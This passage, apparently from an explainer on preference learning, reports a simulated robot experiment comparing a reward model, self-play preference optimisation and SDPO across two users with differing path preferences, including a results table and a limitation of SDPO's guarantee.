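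Farajzadeh and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that moves from one point to another. Both simulated users preferred short paths, but only one preferred paths that avoided grey regions. The initial policy was trained by behavioural cloning on demonstrations that reflected both preferences. The table gives the change in each user's reward and in an equal mixture of the two, measured in standard deviations of the initial policy's reward. The reward-model baseline had access to the users' true rewards.

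| Method | User 1 | User 2 | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.84 | −0.40 | 0.55 |
| Self-play preference optimisation | 1.80 | −0.22 | 1.77 |
| SDPO | 0.62 | 0.44 | 1.09 |

SDPO was the only method that improved the policy for both users, but self-play preference optimisation achieved a larger gain on the equal mixture. The researchers also took 100 trajectories from each policy and paired new ones with old ones. With SDPO, user 1 could prefer the new trajectory in all 100 pairs and user 2 in about 99, whereas with self-play preference optimisation, user 2 could prefer it in only 41.

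SDPO's guarantee is relative to the initial policy. If that policy copies a demonstrator's mistake and even one user ranks the mistake above the alternatives, SDPO cannot move probability away from it.
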